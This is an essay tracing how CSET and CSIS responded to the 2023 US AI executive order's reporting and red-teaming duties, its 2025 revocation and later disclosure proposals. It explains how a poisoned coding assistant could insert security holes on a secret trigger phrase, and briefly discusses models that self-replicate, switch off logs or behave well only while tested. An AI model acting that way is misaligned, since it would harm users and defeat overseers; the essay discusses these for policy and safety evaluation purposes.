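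CSET suggested building testbeds or "cyber ranges" specifically for foundation models. A cyber range is a closed computer network where people can practice attacks without harming anyone. The order already directed NIST to help make test environments available, and CSET thought dedicated ones could be a valuable investment because researchers could keep using them as AI improved.

CSET wanted the choice of testers to depend on the danger. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it wanted specialists to take part, because a model's answer may be dangerous only if the user already knows the field. A trained chemist might turn a vague answer into a working method when a beginner could not, and it takes a chemist to recognize such an answer. Some of the relevant knowledge, particularly about nuclear security, is classified or held mostly by federal employees, so companies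 would need the government's help to run good tests.

CSET wanted the people likely to suffer from discrimination and widespread false answers to help test for them. It admitted that this would take a lot of work, since many of these people would first have to learn what foundation models can do.

CSET also told NIST that developers should protect their test records, including prompts and answers, with access controls and good cybersecurity. This partly addresses the worry about hackers, which neither center had raised in its first commentaries, though CSET's advice covered developers' records, not the government's copies.

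### What prompt testing misses

CSET listed six earlier publications that informed its comment. The one on red-teaming, CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, is about a competition at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023. The White House co-hosted the competition, and thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models. They mostly tried to talk the models into misbehaving, for example by confidently giving a wrong answer to a math problem or revealing a fake credit card number.

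In computer security, a red team tries to break into a building or network as a real attacker would. CSET thought that the term lost some of that meaning when applied to clever prompting, and noted that some experts saw such prompting as closer to stress-testing software. Prompting mainly tests safety, which CSET defined as reducing harm from misuse or malfunction, and can neglect security, the defense of the system against attackers. A thief who copies a model can remove the developer's controls, and a hacker may be able to extract private data through a plugin, an add-on that connects a chatbot to another service.

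CSET also mentioned backdoors, which make a model behave in a certain way when it is given a trigger word or input. Suppose someone tampers with the training data of a programming assistant so that it inserts a security hole whenever a request contains a particular three-word phrase, but writes sound code otherwise. If the phrase can be any three words in order from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000³, or 10^12, possibilities. A red team that sends a million prompts of 100 words each will try about 10^8 three-word sequences. Even if none are repeated, the team's chance of finding the trigger is 10^8 / 10^12, or one in 10,000.

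Real prompts are not random, and an attacker would pick a phrase that testers are unlikely to type, so the true odds would probably be worse. The company could truthfully report that it had tried a million prompts and found no serious flaw. Testers who looked at the whole system would ask who could change the training data, search it for tampering, and check whether anything inspects the assistant's code before it runs. They wouldn't have to guess the phrase, though they might still miss the backdoor.

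CSET warned regulators that without a shared definition of red-teaming, a testing requirement would be "wide open for interpretation". The order defined the term, but broadly enough to cover both an afternoon of prompting and a months-long attempt to steal the model. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University also said there were significant questions about what the term meant and what role the practice could play in regulation.

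The narrow meaning had become the dominant one by the following summer, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024). Most people CSET spoke to at that year's DEF CON took "AI red-teaming" to mean prompting a language model. CSET argued that prompting and traditional security testing assess different things, so neither can replace the other.

The competition had become more rigorous. Participants tested one model against its model card, a document describing how it should behave. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, they had to show that a prompt was statistically likely to produce a bad answer. Software can repeat the prompts automatically, but people still have to decide what counts as a failure. A team of judges spent the whole weekend reviewing reports by hand. CSET also asked, but did not answer, whether policymakers who require red-teaming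 want the same things from it as developers do.

CSET went further in *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), which draws on a workshop it held in December 2024 with people from universities, government and companies. Its most important argument is that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but not that there are none. A company that reports finding nothing has described what happened under certain conditions, on certain days, with certain testers, and an official who treats that report as proof of safety has misunderstood it.

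Participants acknowledged that there were still no best practices for red-teaming, more than four months after the order's deadline for NIST's guidelines. CSET suggested several improvements:

- Test a model with and without its safeguards, to see what the safeguards contribute.
- Measure how much testers must change a prompt to get past the safeguards on different versions of a model. If five changed words defeat one version and 40 defeat the next, the safeguards may have improved.
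- Test whole systems, such as an app that exchanges data with a weather service or a search engine, since testing the language model alone won't reveal flaws in those connections.
- Repeat the tests as models and safeguards change, and add small trial releases to see how ordinary users behave.

CSET also wanted companies to disclose more about their methods and NIST to publish a list of best practices. It considered legal liability as a way to make companies test more carefully, but noted that the harm from AI outputs is hard to quantify.

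### CSIS on testing

In their CSIS commentary, Lewis, Benson and Frank said much less about the content of tests. They called red-teaming a major element of the order and described it as stress-testing programs for holes or safety oversights. They noted that the G7, a group of large advanced economies, had also called for it in documents released the same day. They did not discuss who should do the testing or which dangers it should cover, and were more interested in how companies would react to having to share the results.

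Gregory Allen came closer to these questions when he interviewed Kelly at CSIS in July 2024. He called the reporting duty the order's "one requirement that was levied upon industry" and asked why the administration had used the Defense Production Act. He also asked whether companies would have to report safety failures. Kelly replied that BIS had not yet finalized its rules.

Five days earlier, the AI Safety Institute had published draft guidance called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices. Kelly said it was about preventing deliberate misuse, such as faked depictions of events, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons. Allen said a language model had just written a computer game for him from a description in everyday English. The same game had once taken him months to program, and he thought people without technical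 skills might get software for cyberattacks in the same way.

Allen did defend safety work in general. He told Kelly that few people would buy an electric car with a 10 percent chance of bursting into flames, and he expected safer AI to win more users too. In December 2024 he discussed the institute's tests of unreleased models with Buchanan, at an event recorded in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). Participation was voluntary, but Allen compared the tests to those of the federal road-safety agency and predicted that "all of your customers are going to want you to do it." His clearest support for testing was for this voluntary program, which was separate from the reports that the order required.

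CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* cites red-team exercises as evidence about the size of the danger from biological weapons. In those exercises, teams with language models performed about as well as teams without them. This was a fair reason for caution about the more alarming claims of the time. By CSET's later reasoning, though, the results apply only to the models and people tested, and a stronger model or a more skilled team could produce different ones.

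### Human control and self-replication

The order addressed loss of control in two places. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model listed evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation" as an example of a serious danger, and under its interim rule companies had to report the results of any self-replication tests they had run. A model that could copy its weights to other computers and run there would be hard to switch off, because its operators would have to find every copy. Testers can give a model access to a computer and see how many of the necessary steps it completes, such as locating its weights, renting a server and starting a copy.

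Neither center discussed these passages in its main pieces on the order. Tessa Baker's post for CSET quotes the definition of a dual-use foundation model but stops just before the examples. Those examples cover weapons and hacking as well as human control, so the cut was unlikely to be aimed at any one of them. But Baker returns to biological and cyber risks later in the post and does not return to human control, even when warning against too narrow a view of AI's dangers.

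The newsletter and The Hoya's (2024) account of CSET's January 2024 panel don't mention the clause either. The tracker by Kinoshita and colleagues lists agencies' tasks and deadlines, so it wouldn't have included a definition. CSET's comment to NIST mentions neither self-replication nor evasion of control. Its closest remark is that an AI system "can intentionally cause harm", which it doesn't explain and which may only mean that someone built or used the system to do harm. CSET's three articles on red-teaming don't mention either subject.

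At CSIS, Lewis, Benson and Frank praised the order for avoiding phrases like "existential risk" and focusing on "concrete problems", which they listed as security and safety, privacy, and discrimination. This praise doesn't imply that they rejected the human-control clause. Existential risk usually means a danger of human extinction or permanent ruin, but a model can evade oversight in a small way, for instance by switching off the log that records its actions. They may not have noticed the clause, since they quoted the fact sheet's sentence on reporting, which doesn't list any dangers.

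Still, it is odd to praise the order for leaving out the phrase without mentioning that the order included one of the main fears behind the phrase. Allen could have discussed that fear with Kelly when he brought up the open letter calling for a pause in AI research. Instead, he asked her whether safety meant slowing down, and they agreed that safety helped people adopt AI.

Other groups did notice the passage. On 2 November 2023, CNAS published an annotated copy of the order that reprinted all three example dangers. Scharre called them "somewhat speculative" but added that early signs in the best models suggested that future systems could have such abilities. His comment was only two sentences long and did not single out human control. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, answered the same NIST request as CSET. Its *Response to the RFI related to NIST’s assignments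 under the Executive Order* (Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung, 2024) focused on dual-use foundation models as the order defined them.

The centers' silence has a good innocent explanation. CSIS was covering a 36-page order in a short commentary within days, and Baker set out only "to briefly summarize" the order's longest section. CSET had also written about advanced AI elsewhere. Its newsletter pointed readers to Toner and Fist's paper and to another, *Skating to Where the Puck Is Going*, on anticipating and managing the risks of frontier systems. NIST named weapons, hacking and bias in its request but not self-replication, deception or evasion of human control, so CSET was answering the questions it was given.

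CSET also tended to classify harm by its effects, such as injury, financial loss, damaged property or violated rights. An AI system that escaped human control would cause the same kinds of harm, so a researcher using CSET's categories might see no need for a separate category for loss of control. A researcher can also take loss of control seriously and still focus on problems that have already hurt people.

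This explains any single omission well, but it is less convincing for all of them together. NIST said its list of topics was not exhaustive, and it invited comments on "harmful or dangerous capabilities". CSET used only 11 of the 25 pages allowed. BIS had sent out its compulsory survey only a week before CSET replied, so the order's request for self-replication results was not obscure.

CSET's recommendations were also closely related to loss of control. A chatbot needs tools and permissions to copy itself, and CSET wanted testers to examine systems that had them. A deceptive model could recognize a test and behave well until it ended, which would strengthen CSET's later argument that a clean result doesn't prove safety. CSET's advice would have improved tests for both self-copying and deception, though it named neither. The centers most likely left out loss of control because they gave it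 a low priority, not because they opposed testing for it.

That could have affected what companies reported. The interim list, which mentioned self-replication, applied only until NIST produced guidance on red-team testing. The July 2024 draft was about people deliberately misusing models, which doesn't include a model copying itself without being asked. If companies had based their reports on that draft, they might have left out results on self-replication unless BIS asked for them separately, as its proposed rule would have allowed. Neither center is known to have asked NIST to fill the gap.

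## How did they respond when the order was revoked?

Donald Trump campaigned on repealing the 2023 order. Three days after the election, Fortune (2024) reported that the Republican platform called the order "dangerous" and a source of "Radical Leftwing ideas" about AI. Trump had promised to revoke it on "day one" and did, so researchers had almost eleven weeks after the election to argue for keeping some or all of it. Neither center appears to have published anything in that time urging him to keep or drop it. In the first month after the revocation, both wrote that the government would learn less about companies' models, but neither said whether that was a loss.

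### From the election to the inauguration

In *What a Second Trump Term Means for AI Policy*, an excerpt from CSET's newsletter of 21 November 2024, Friedland listed the order first among the highlights of Biden's AI policy and the reporting duty first among the order's contents. He mentioned the promised repeal and cited Deb Raji, a fellow at Mozilla, who said that executive branch policies are much easier to undo than laws. Because Republicans had won both houses of Congress, he thought legislators were unlikely to revive much of Biden's program, but he gave no opinion on whether they should.

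CSIS discussed the coming change more than once. *Predicting AI Policy in the Second Trump Administration*, a CSIS podcast episode recorded after the election, has a segment of just under four minutes on safety, between those on national security and export controls. On 9 December the center held a day-long conference on AI policy. The panel on Trump's plans had a *New York Times* reporter as moderator and three outside speakers, so nobody from CSIS had to take a position. The speakers came from the Abundance Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the R Street Institute, all conservative or free-market groups.

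The panelists expected Trump to revoke the order, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Kara Frederick of Heritage said that "guardrails matter" but that the term "AI safety" had become "radioactive in some very conservative circles." If she was right, a research center hoping to influence the new administration had a reason to argue for something other than AI safety. There is no evidence that either center reasoned this way.

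An hour later, Gregory Allen interviewed Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI. Allen asked which parts of the order "absolutely" had to continue after a repeal, according to the transcript in CSIS's *U.S. Priorities for Domestic and International AI Governance* (2024). Buchanan listed infrastructure, safe systems, skilled workers, the use of AI in national security, and stopping China from building the technology on its own. He did not defend the reporting duty, though this was the best opening anyone at either center gave for doing so. He expected "far more continuity than not continuity."

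Allen replied that AI had been a fairly bipartisan subject during Trump's first term, when his own orders included work on safety and standards. He then discussed the AI Safety Institute's voluntary tests. Buchanan had already described the administration's approach as non-regulatory. That was a shrewd way to present it to the incoming team, but it hardly fit the one part of the order that imposed requirements on AI developers.

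Others argued that parts of the order should be kept. Three days before the conference, a center on business and human rights at NYU Stern published *Trump Should Keep His New AI and Crypto Czar, David Sacks, Accountable* (2024). It argued that several of the order's provisions were consistent with Trump's own past statements, and cited a poll in which 76 percent of Republican voters preferred mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models.

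### The orders of 20 and 23 January

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancels it along with 77 of Biden's other orders and memoranda. The opening section criticizes diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism". The document mentions AI only in the title of the revoked order, so Trump gave no reason that day for ending the reporting duty in particular.

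Trump also ordered two reviews. The heads of his domestic and economic policy councils had to examine everything agencies had done under the 78 revoked documents, and rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate. The national security adviser had to review all of Biden's national security memoranda, including the one on AI from October 2024, and recommend within 45 days which to cancel.

Three days later Trump signed a separate order about AI alone, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). It contained these instructions:

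1. The president's advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security would immediately review all actions taken under "the revoked" order of 2023.
2. Agencies would suspend, revise or rescind any action that conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". If that took time, they would grant whatever exemptions the law allowed in the meantime.
3. The White House budget office would revise two memoranda on the government's own use and purchase of AI within 60 days.
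4. The three advisers would produce an action plan within 180 days, by 22 July 2025.

Many summaries merge the two orders. CSET's February newsletter said Trump had signed an order revoking Biden's and calling for an action plan, though no single order did both. The OECD (2026), an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, attributes the revocation to the second order and gives that order the date of the first. Trump himself made the mistake in a December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), where he wrote that he had revoked his predecessor's policy "pursuant to" the order of 23 January.

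The confusion probably comes from the second order's introduction, which says that the order "revokes certain existing AI policies", although no later clause revokes anything. CSET's own archive, AGORA, has the sequence right in *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes the 2023 order as already revoked. Trump described it the same way in a letter to Congress of 17 March, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

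The three-day error makes little difference to a company that no longer had to report, but it matters more for reading CSET's verdict on "Trump's new order". Read literally, that phrase means the order of 23 January, which had small immediate effects because Trump had already revoked Biden's order. But CSET's reason was that agencies had finished most of Biden's tasks, so it evidently meant to assess the revocation as well.

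### What stopped and what continued

| Part of Biden's AI policy | What happened |
|---|---|
| Developers' duty to report | Ended on 20 January |
| Proposed rule on quarterly reports | Never final; frozen |
| Proposed rule on foreign cloud customers | Never final; frozen |
| Finished reports, guidelines and testing tools | Remained available |
| AI Safety Institute | Continued, with its future uncertain |
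| Pilot of the National AI Research Resource | Continued, with new projects in doubt |
| Agencies' chief AI officers | Stayed in their posts |
| Budget office memoranda on government AI | Stood until April 2025 |
| National security memorandum on AI | Stood, under review |
| January 2025 orders on AI infrastructure and cybersecurity | Not revoked with the 2023 order |

The most careful early account of these effects is *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*, written by David Robusto for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI is an advocacy group that had campaigned for Congress to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. Robusto thought finished projects would probably survive, while guidelines, continuing programs and regulations were more vulnerable. Trump had also frozen federal rulemaking on his first day, which stopped both of the Commerce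 Department's unfinished rules, so they might have stalled even if he had left the 2023 order alone.

Several writers were wrong about the AI Safety Institute. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, correctly dated the institute to the weeks after the 2023 order, but according to the summary above his *Lawfare* article, Trump had reversed the creation of "infrastructure for testing frontier AI models". The institute was the main part of that infrastructure, and it still existed. The Commerce Department had created it under older powers, as Robusto explained, so the revocation removed a reason for its work but did not close it.

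The Defense Production Act also remained in force. Trump's order did not change agencies' statutory powers, so BIS could probably have sent AI companies another survey as part of its ordinary studies of industry, though it no longer had an instruction from the president to do so. The legal basis for the cloud provisions remained in place too. Biden had relied on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity for those provisions, and Trump told Congress in his March letter that the emergency was still in effect.

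The January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, the subject of Allen's second emergency podcast, lasted six months. Trump revoked it on 23 July, according to the notes to federal law in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

### CSET's verdict

In its newsletter of 20 February 2025, CSET called the immediate effects of the repeal "not particularly far-reaching" because agencies had completed "the vast majority" of the tasks Biden had set. It named one "key ongoing feature" that had ended, the requirement that developers of particularly powerful models share details about training and disclose their red-teaming results. CSET added that other remnants, such as the chief AI officers, would "require more deliberate action to undo."

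CSET was right to single out the reporting duty, and readers of the newsletter would have known that the duty had ended. But CSET didn't say what the government had learned from the reports, whether losing them would matter, or whether anyone should bring them back.

Elsewhere in the same issue, CSET used "far-reaching" for two other subjects: the administration's cuts to the federal workforce and a trade memorandum that might lead to tighter controls on chips. The cuts were directly relevant to frontier safety. CSET relayed reports that NIST was about to fire 497 people and that the AI Safety Institute might lose staff too. In 2023, Tessa Baker had asked whether the government would have people able to evaluate companies' reports. Losing those people could well do more damage than losing the reports, so CSET's emphasis on the cuts was reasonable.

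The newsletter also lists four reports and eight articles and podcasts recently produced by CSET's staff. Half of the articles and podcasts were about DeepSeek or competition with China, and none has the repeal in its title. One of the reports, by Dixon and Frase, lists what compulsory incident reports should contain. CSET therefore promoted one kind of mandatory reporting and noted the end of another in the same issue, without connecting the two.

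### Was the effect limited?

Many people who did not object to the 2023 order agreed with CSET. The Council on Foreign Relations, a research organization, wrote in *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* that the repeal had "little substantive impact". Robusto called the immediate impact limited. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who ran the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, said in the Associated Press' *Trump Rescinds Biden’s Executive Order on AI Safety* that the order's work was "completed, whether or not it's rescinded."

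They were right about the number of tasks. Buchanan had told Allen in December that agencies had delivered everything on time. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes a few deadlines that fell in 2025 but otherwise describes the same record. The revocation could not undo reports that agencies had already published.

Counting tasks understates the importance of the reporting duty, though. It was one of more than 100 items with deadlines, and an official could mark it complete once BIS had sent out its survey, but it was also nearly the only part of the order that placed a continuing obligation on private AI developers. Axios' *Trump rolls back Biden AI executive order* (2025) reported that agencies had already carried out much of the order, but that the requirement to share safety results "is now gone". Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s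 Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) opened by reporting an immediate halt to key safety and transparency requirements.

It is harder to say how much information the government lost. BIS had never finished its quarterly reporting rule, so the revocation did not interrupt regular reports, and the answers to its 2024 survey were secret. If Trump had kept the order but let the rule lapse, officials might still have received very little.

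On the other hand, the reporting duty ended just as it was about to matter more. A month after the revocation, xAI released Grok-3, the first model known to have passed the compute threshold, and other developers were approaching that threshold. In the first weeks the government lost perhaps a few updates from a few companies, but by 2026 it was missing compulsory reports on a whole generation of models. CSET's claim is accurate because it covers only "immediate" effects, but it would have understated the effects over several years.

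The tasks that agencies had completed included the budget office's two memoranda on government AI. But the office replaced both in early April, less than three months after the revocation, according to Just Security's *Trump’s AI Strategy Takes Shape*.

### CSIS's commentary and podcast

Matt Pearl, director of CSIS's Strategic Technologies Program, reviewed Trump's first week in *Trump’s Moves to Modernize U.S. Technology Policy*. James Lewis had held the same post when he co-wrote the center's 2023 commentary. Pearl wrote that Trump's two orders moved Washington away from any effort to "examine the details" of companies' models.

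That description captures the direction of policy well, but it makes the old system sound more intrusive than it was. Officials examined models directly only in the AI Safety Institute's voluntary program, which Trump had not ended.

Pearl saw one possible exception to the shift. The order of 23 January called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and Trump had used similar language in the new charter of his council of science advisers. Pearl thought that if Trump meant it, the government might still get involved in the content of models. Companies have to shape what their products say because customers expect some civility, and those companies might fear penalties for getting it wrong. Pearl saw a tension between policing bias and outcompeting other countries, and he wanted officials and industry to keep discussing it.

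His main worry about AI was that the new policy might hold back American companies. He gave this a full paragraph, and the end of federal scrutiny one sentence. The worry was fair, because a rule against "ideological bias" is much vaguer than a duty to report test results, and a company would find it harder to know whether it had complied.

Pearl then wrote that "equal attention" should go to the orders Trump had not revoked, especially Biden's orders on cybersecurity. He took Trump's keeping them as evidence that the administration didn't want to give foreign adversaries new openings after a hack of the Treasury Department and the Salt Typhoon intrusions into American telecommunications networks. He expected rules that protect critical infrastructure to last longest, because both parties supported them.

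Pearl expressed neither praise nor regret about the reporting duty, though he judged other policies. He called a plan to modernize government software "laudable" and insisted that any deal over the video app TikTok remove Chinese influence. These choices suggest that he considered cybersecurity and foreign influence more pressing. It would be wrong to infer that he opposed the duty, because he was covering a week of orders on everything from cryptocurrency to government efficiency in eight paragraphs.

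CSIS's podcast discussed the repeal on 27 January in *Week 1 of the Trump administration, AGI timelines, and DeepSeek* (2025). According to the episode's running order, the repeal took up just under nine of the 81 minutes, and Trump's own AI order between five and six. The hosts then spent an hour with Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, discussing a planned $500 billion data-center venture called Stargate, company leaders' predictions about human-level AI, and DeepSeek, which alone took about 29 minutes. Two weeks earlier, CSIS had given a full emergency episode to the chip-export rule and, the next day, another to energy.

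The hosts could have either defended or dismissed the policy in nine minutes, so the timings show only how they ranked the week's news. DeepSeek's latest model had come out on the day of the revocation, and its success had shaken the stock market by the time the episode appeared, so almost any other news would have seemed minor.

### Critics and supporters of the repeal

The centers sounded quite different from people who openly took a side. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under Biden, told the Associated Press that this was a "politically motivated repeal with no thoughtful replacement". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked in the same office, commented in *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He expected companies to feel free to pause safety measures and perhaps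 to resist working with safety institutes abroad. He said the industry had long argued that it could govern itself voluntarily, and the country was now "in the middle of a live experiment" to find out whether it could.

Supporters of the repeal were at least as blunt. Bob Gourley, a former technology chief at the Defense Intelligence Agency, cheered the end of an order that "AI doomers & decels" had worked for, according to The Washington Times (2025). "Decels" is a mocking term for people who want to slow AI down. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation called Biden's policy a "dangerous framework" in the Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* (2025). He argued that agencies had gained closed-door access to the most powerful models and could press developers to make "fixes" before release, which he called an attempt to "encode censorship into AI".

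The text of the order gives Cochrane little support. Officials could not demand changes or delay a release, and the AI Safety Institute got early access only to models from the two companies that had agreed to it, OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials could still pressure a company informally, and because the reports were secret, nobody outside could check whether that had happened. As evidence, Cochrane cited historically inaccurate images from Google's Gemini, which show that a company can overcorrect for bias but not that the government told it to.

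The Lexington Institute's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China* cited the reporting duty as an example of government control and described it as a requirement to "run and share" safety tests. The order did not require companies to run tests. Its supporters had often made the same mistake, but here it made the burden on companies look heavier.

Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told the *Examiner* that the 2023 order had created a "litany of vague and burdensome" rules, and he expected Trump's replacement to be better. Yet he thought that "some basic monitoring and oversight capacity for the top AI labs" was essential for national security. He didn't ask Trump to restore the reporting duty, and he was glad that the AI Safety Institute remained. But he gave a reason for the government to keep watching the leading developers, and neither Pearl's commentary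 nor CSET's newsletter did.

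## What did they ask for after the repeal?

In March 2025, less than two months after the repeal, CSET recommended that the government set up procedures to collect information from AI companies about how they develop their models. That proposal and a CSET blog post four months later seem to be the closest either center came to asking for the reporting duty back. CSIS spent much of 2025 on chips and electricity. In June 2026, two of its researchers publicly complained that Trump was regulating AI too lightly.

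### CSET's advice to the White House

In February 2025 the White House science office asked the public what should go into the AI action plan that Trump had ordered. CSET's *RFI Response* (2025) is a 15-page answer to that request for information, and the center credited it to its whole staff.

CSET argued that vital knowledge about frontier models was shut up inside the companies that built them. Officials needed to see how those companies worked if they were to foresee threats to national security and react to sudden jumps in ability. It therefore proposed reporting procedures, which could require companies to document:

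- how they trained a model, and in what environments;
- unexpected or worrying abilities they found in it;
- the specification, sometimes called a constitution, that describes how the company wants the model to behave;
- their evaluations of the model.

A company complying with the 2023 order would already have reported on its training and its red-team tests. CSET added the specification to these but left out the protection of model weights, large computing clusters, and planned training runs. It named no threshold, so it is unclear which companies would have had to report, and it cited no law that could compel them. It did not suggest another survey under the Defense Production Act or mention the revoked order.

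Two other CSET recommendations would be fully useful only if companies had something to report. CSET wanted the Commerce Department to receive, sort and pass on reports about how far frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also wanted a secure hotline that AI company employees could use if, for example, their employer failed to report a model capability that threatened national security.

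The submission also discusses loss of control, which CSET's main pieces on the 2023 order did not. CSET asked the Department of Homeland Security to work with AI companies to prepare for emergencies that could result from malicious use of AI systems or loss of control over them. It also wanted the AI Safety Institute to build benchmarks for how well a model can deceive, how useful it is to weapon makers, and how well it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

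CSET asked for standards for testing before release. It observed that companies' own safety frameworks often lacked detail and that companies could easily weaken or abandon them under competitive pressure. This is a good argument for a law, but CSET used it to call for the institute to write standards for internal and external safety tests, cybersecurity and retesting. CSET also wanted agencies to put testing requirements, such as disclosure of red-team results, into their purchasing rules, so only companies selling to the government would have had to test anything.

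Its firmest requests were about reporting incidents. Federal agencies would have to report failures in sensitive uses of AI, such as predicting whether an offender will commit another crime, and suppliers would have to tell the agency about an incident within 24 hours of discovering it. Regulators in fields like health care and finance would run the mix of compulsory and voluntary reporting that Dixon and Frase had designed.

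Evaluation and standards take up about two and a half pages, more than any other subject. Export controls take up about one page, in which CSET mostly asks BIS to study the effects of its controls before and after imposing them. Apprenticeships, community colleges and scholarships fill about a page and a half. The paper has no section on energy and no proposal on visas, though CSET had pressed hard for higher visa caps in 2023.

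CSET condensed the submission to 12 recommendations for its website. They include incident reporting, whistleblower protection and evaluation, but not the procedures for collecting reports from developers, which CSET evidently didn't count among its main requests. The closest item is a call for better "private sector cooperation" in anticipating threats.

### What others told the White House

Few other respondents made bolder proposals. Just Security compared the answers of about a dozen companies and groups. Google opposed compulsory disclosures that would give away trade secrets or show adversaries how to get around a model's protections, and OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the government.

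The request most like the old reporting duty came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) asked officials to prepare for requiring reports of training runs and deployments "above some threshold of scale", with the condition that they consider such steps "as future circumstances may warrant". Trump had just repealed a similar rule, so it was a poor time to demand a new one. CSET's caution looks fairly ordinary beside METR's.

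CSIS is not in Just Security's comparison, and no submission from it has been found. About 24 minutes of its 26 March podcast covered AI companies' answers, according to episode descriptions on Podfriend, a podcast directory. Its publications that month covered other topics. The Wadhwani AI Center wrote about what DeepSeek meant for export controls, and Joseph Majkut co-wrote two reports on the electricity AI data centers would need.

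The Podfriend list also gives a rough idea of CSIS's priorities over the year. The center released 41 episodes between the repeal and late December 2025, and 17 of their descriptions mention chip exports or the controls on them. About four mention rules written specifically for developers of frontier models, and two of those are on the European Union's code of practice. The descriptions give only topics, so they don't show what the hosts thought of those rules.

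### A case for compulsory disclosure

Kendrea Beers, who contributed to CSET's March submission, made a fuller argument in *Beyond Corporate Promises*, a post CSET published on 21 July 2025. She began with leading companies' voluntary promises, made at a summit in Seoul the year before, to manage severe risks and be open about how they did so. She thought the promises of openness were too abstract. The government understood earlier technologies because it had helped to fund and develop them, but it did not have the same insight into frontier AI.

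Beers wrote that "legislative action may be required" if companies did not publish three kinds of information voluntarily:

- the specification used to train a model, so that outsiders could judge whether its behavior was intended;
- their approach to assessing and reducing risks, with enough evidence from evaluations and red-team tests for outside experts to form their own opinions;
- who had access to the most advanced abilities, especially in hacking and military strategy, which could help a few people gather power.

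More sensitive information would go to the government. Companies might not want to publicize a new ability or a harmful incident, and officials might prefer to keep an ability quiet while they decided how to respond. Beers suggested that these reports could go to BIS or to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the administration's name since June for the AI Safety Institute. If an outside evaluator found that a model had become much better at cyberattacks, for example, the chosen office could alert the Department of Homeland Security.

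BIS had collected companies' reports in 2024, but Beers didn't mention this or the 2023 order. Her scheme improves on the old duty by letting independent experts check much of the evidence. The earlier reports were secret, so nobody outside government could tell whether they were useful. But she did not ask for notice of planned training runs, so officials might learn about a model only after its developer had built it.

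Beers treated legislation as a fallback. She concluded that the government could carry out many of her measures with its existing powers and money, and that there was "no need to wait for comprehensive regulation or legislation". Still, her post contains the clearest statement by anyone at either center after the repeal that Congress might have to make frontier developers disclose their test results. She also wanted defense and intelligence research agencies to study how to "disrupt the operation of rogue agents", meaning AI systems that act on their own outside anyone's control.

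### The action plan of July 2025

The White House released its action plan two days later. Within the week, CSET published a summary of the 23-page document, which has sections on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. According to CSET, the plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with developers". It also proposed research on controlling AI systems, guidelines for federal agencies that run their own evaluations, and better preparation for incidents. It would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. The summary mentions no reporting requirement for developers.

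CSET didn't remark on that. It found two notable omissions, renewable energy and immigration, and considered immigration the more striking because many respondents had told the White House that the country needed foreign talent. CSET's own submission had not made that point.

It also reported without comment that the plan would use the Defense Production Act to support advanced manufacturing. That use is closer to what opponents of the reporting duty had said the law was for.

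The summary was a quick guide for newsletter readers, so it is weak evidence of what CSET's researchers thought was missing. By November 2025, CSET also offered a tracker of the plan's provisions, as it had for Biden's order. Longterm Wiki has a copy of the plan tracker.

CSIS's most visible response was to host Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, who helped write the plan. He discussed it at the Wadhwani center on 30 July. The description on Podfriend presents the event as a chance to hear the administration's vision, which is normal when a research center hosts an official.

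The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) went further than either of them that autumn. It wanted the government to have a plan ready to mandate information sharing and testing if voluntary measures failed. Beers's fallback was similar but covered only disclosure.

### State laws and the order against them

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, as the trade publication The Paypers explained in November 2026. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to publish similar frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will go further than both states by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster.

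California and New York borrowed the 2023 order's figure of 10^26 operations, but the main duties they impose are closer to what Beers and CSET's incident specialists had proposed. Companies have to tell the public how they manage risks and tell the state when something goes wrong. These duties don't include the order's most distinctive requirement, that a company tell the federal government about a large training run before starting it.

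In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington research center, called SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". CSIS devoted a podcast episode to the law on 9 October. The hosts compared it with SB 1047, the stricter bill that California's governor had vetoed, and spent about 16 minutes on what companies of different sizes had to disclose, according to Podfriend. They had spent just over half as long on the repeal of the 2023 order in January. CSET does not seem to have published an assessment of SB 53, even though the law did much of what Beers had asked for.

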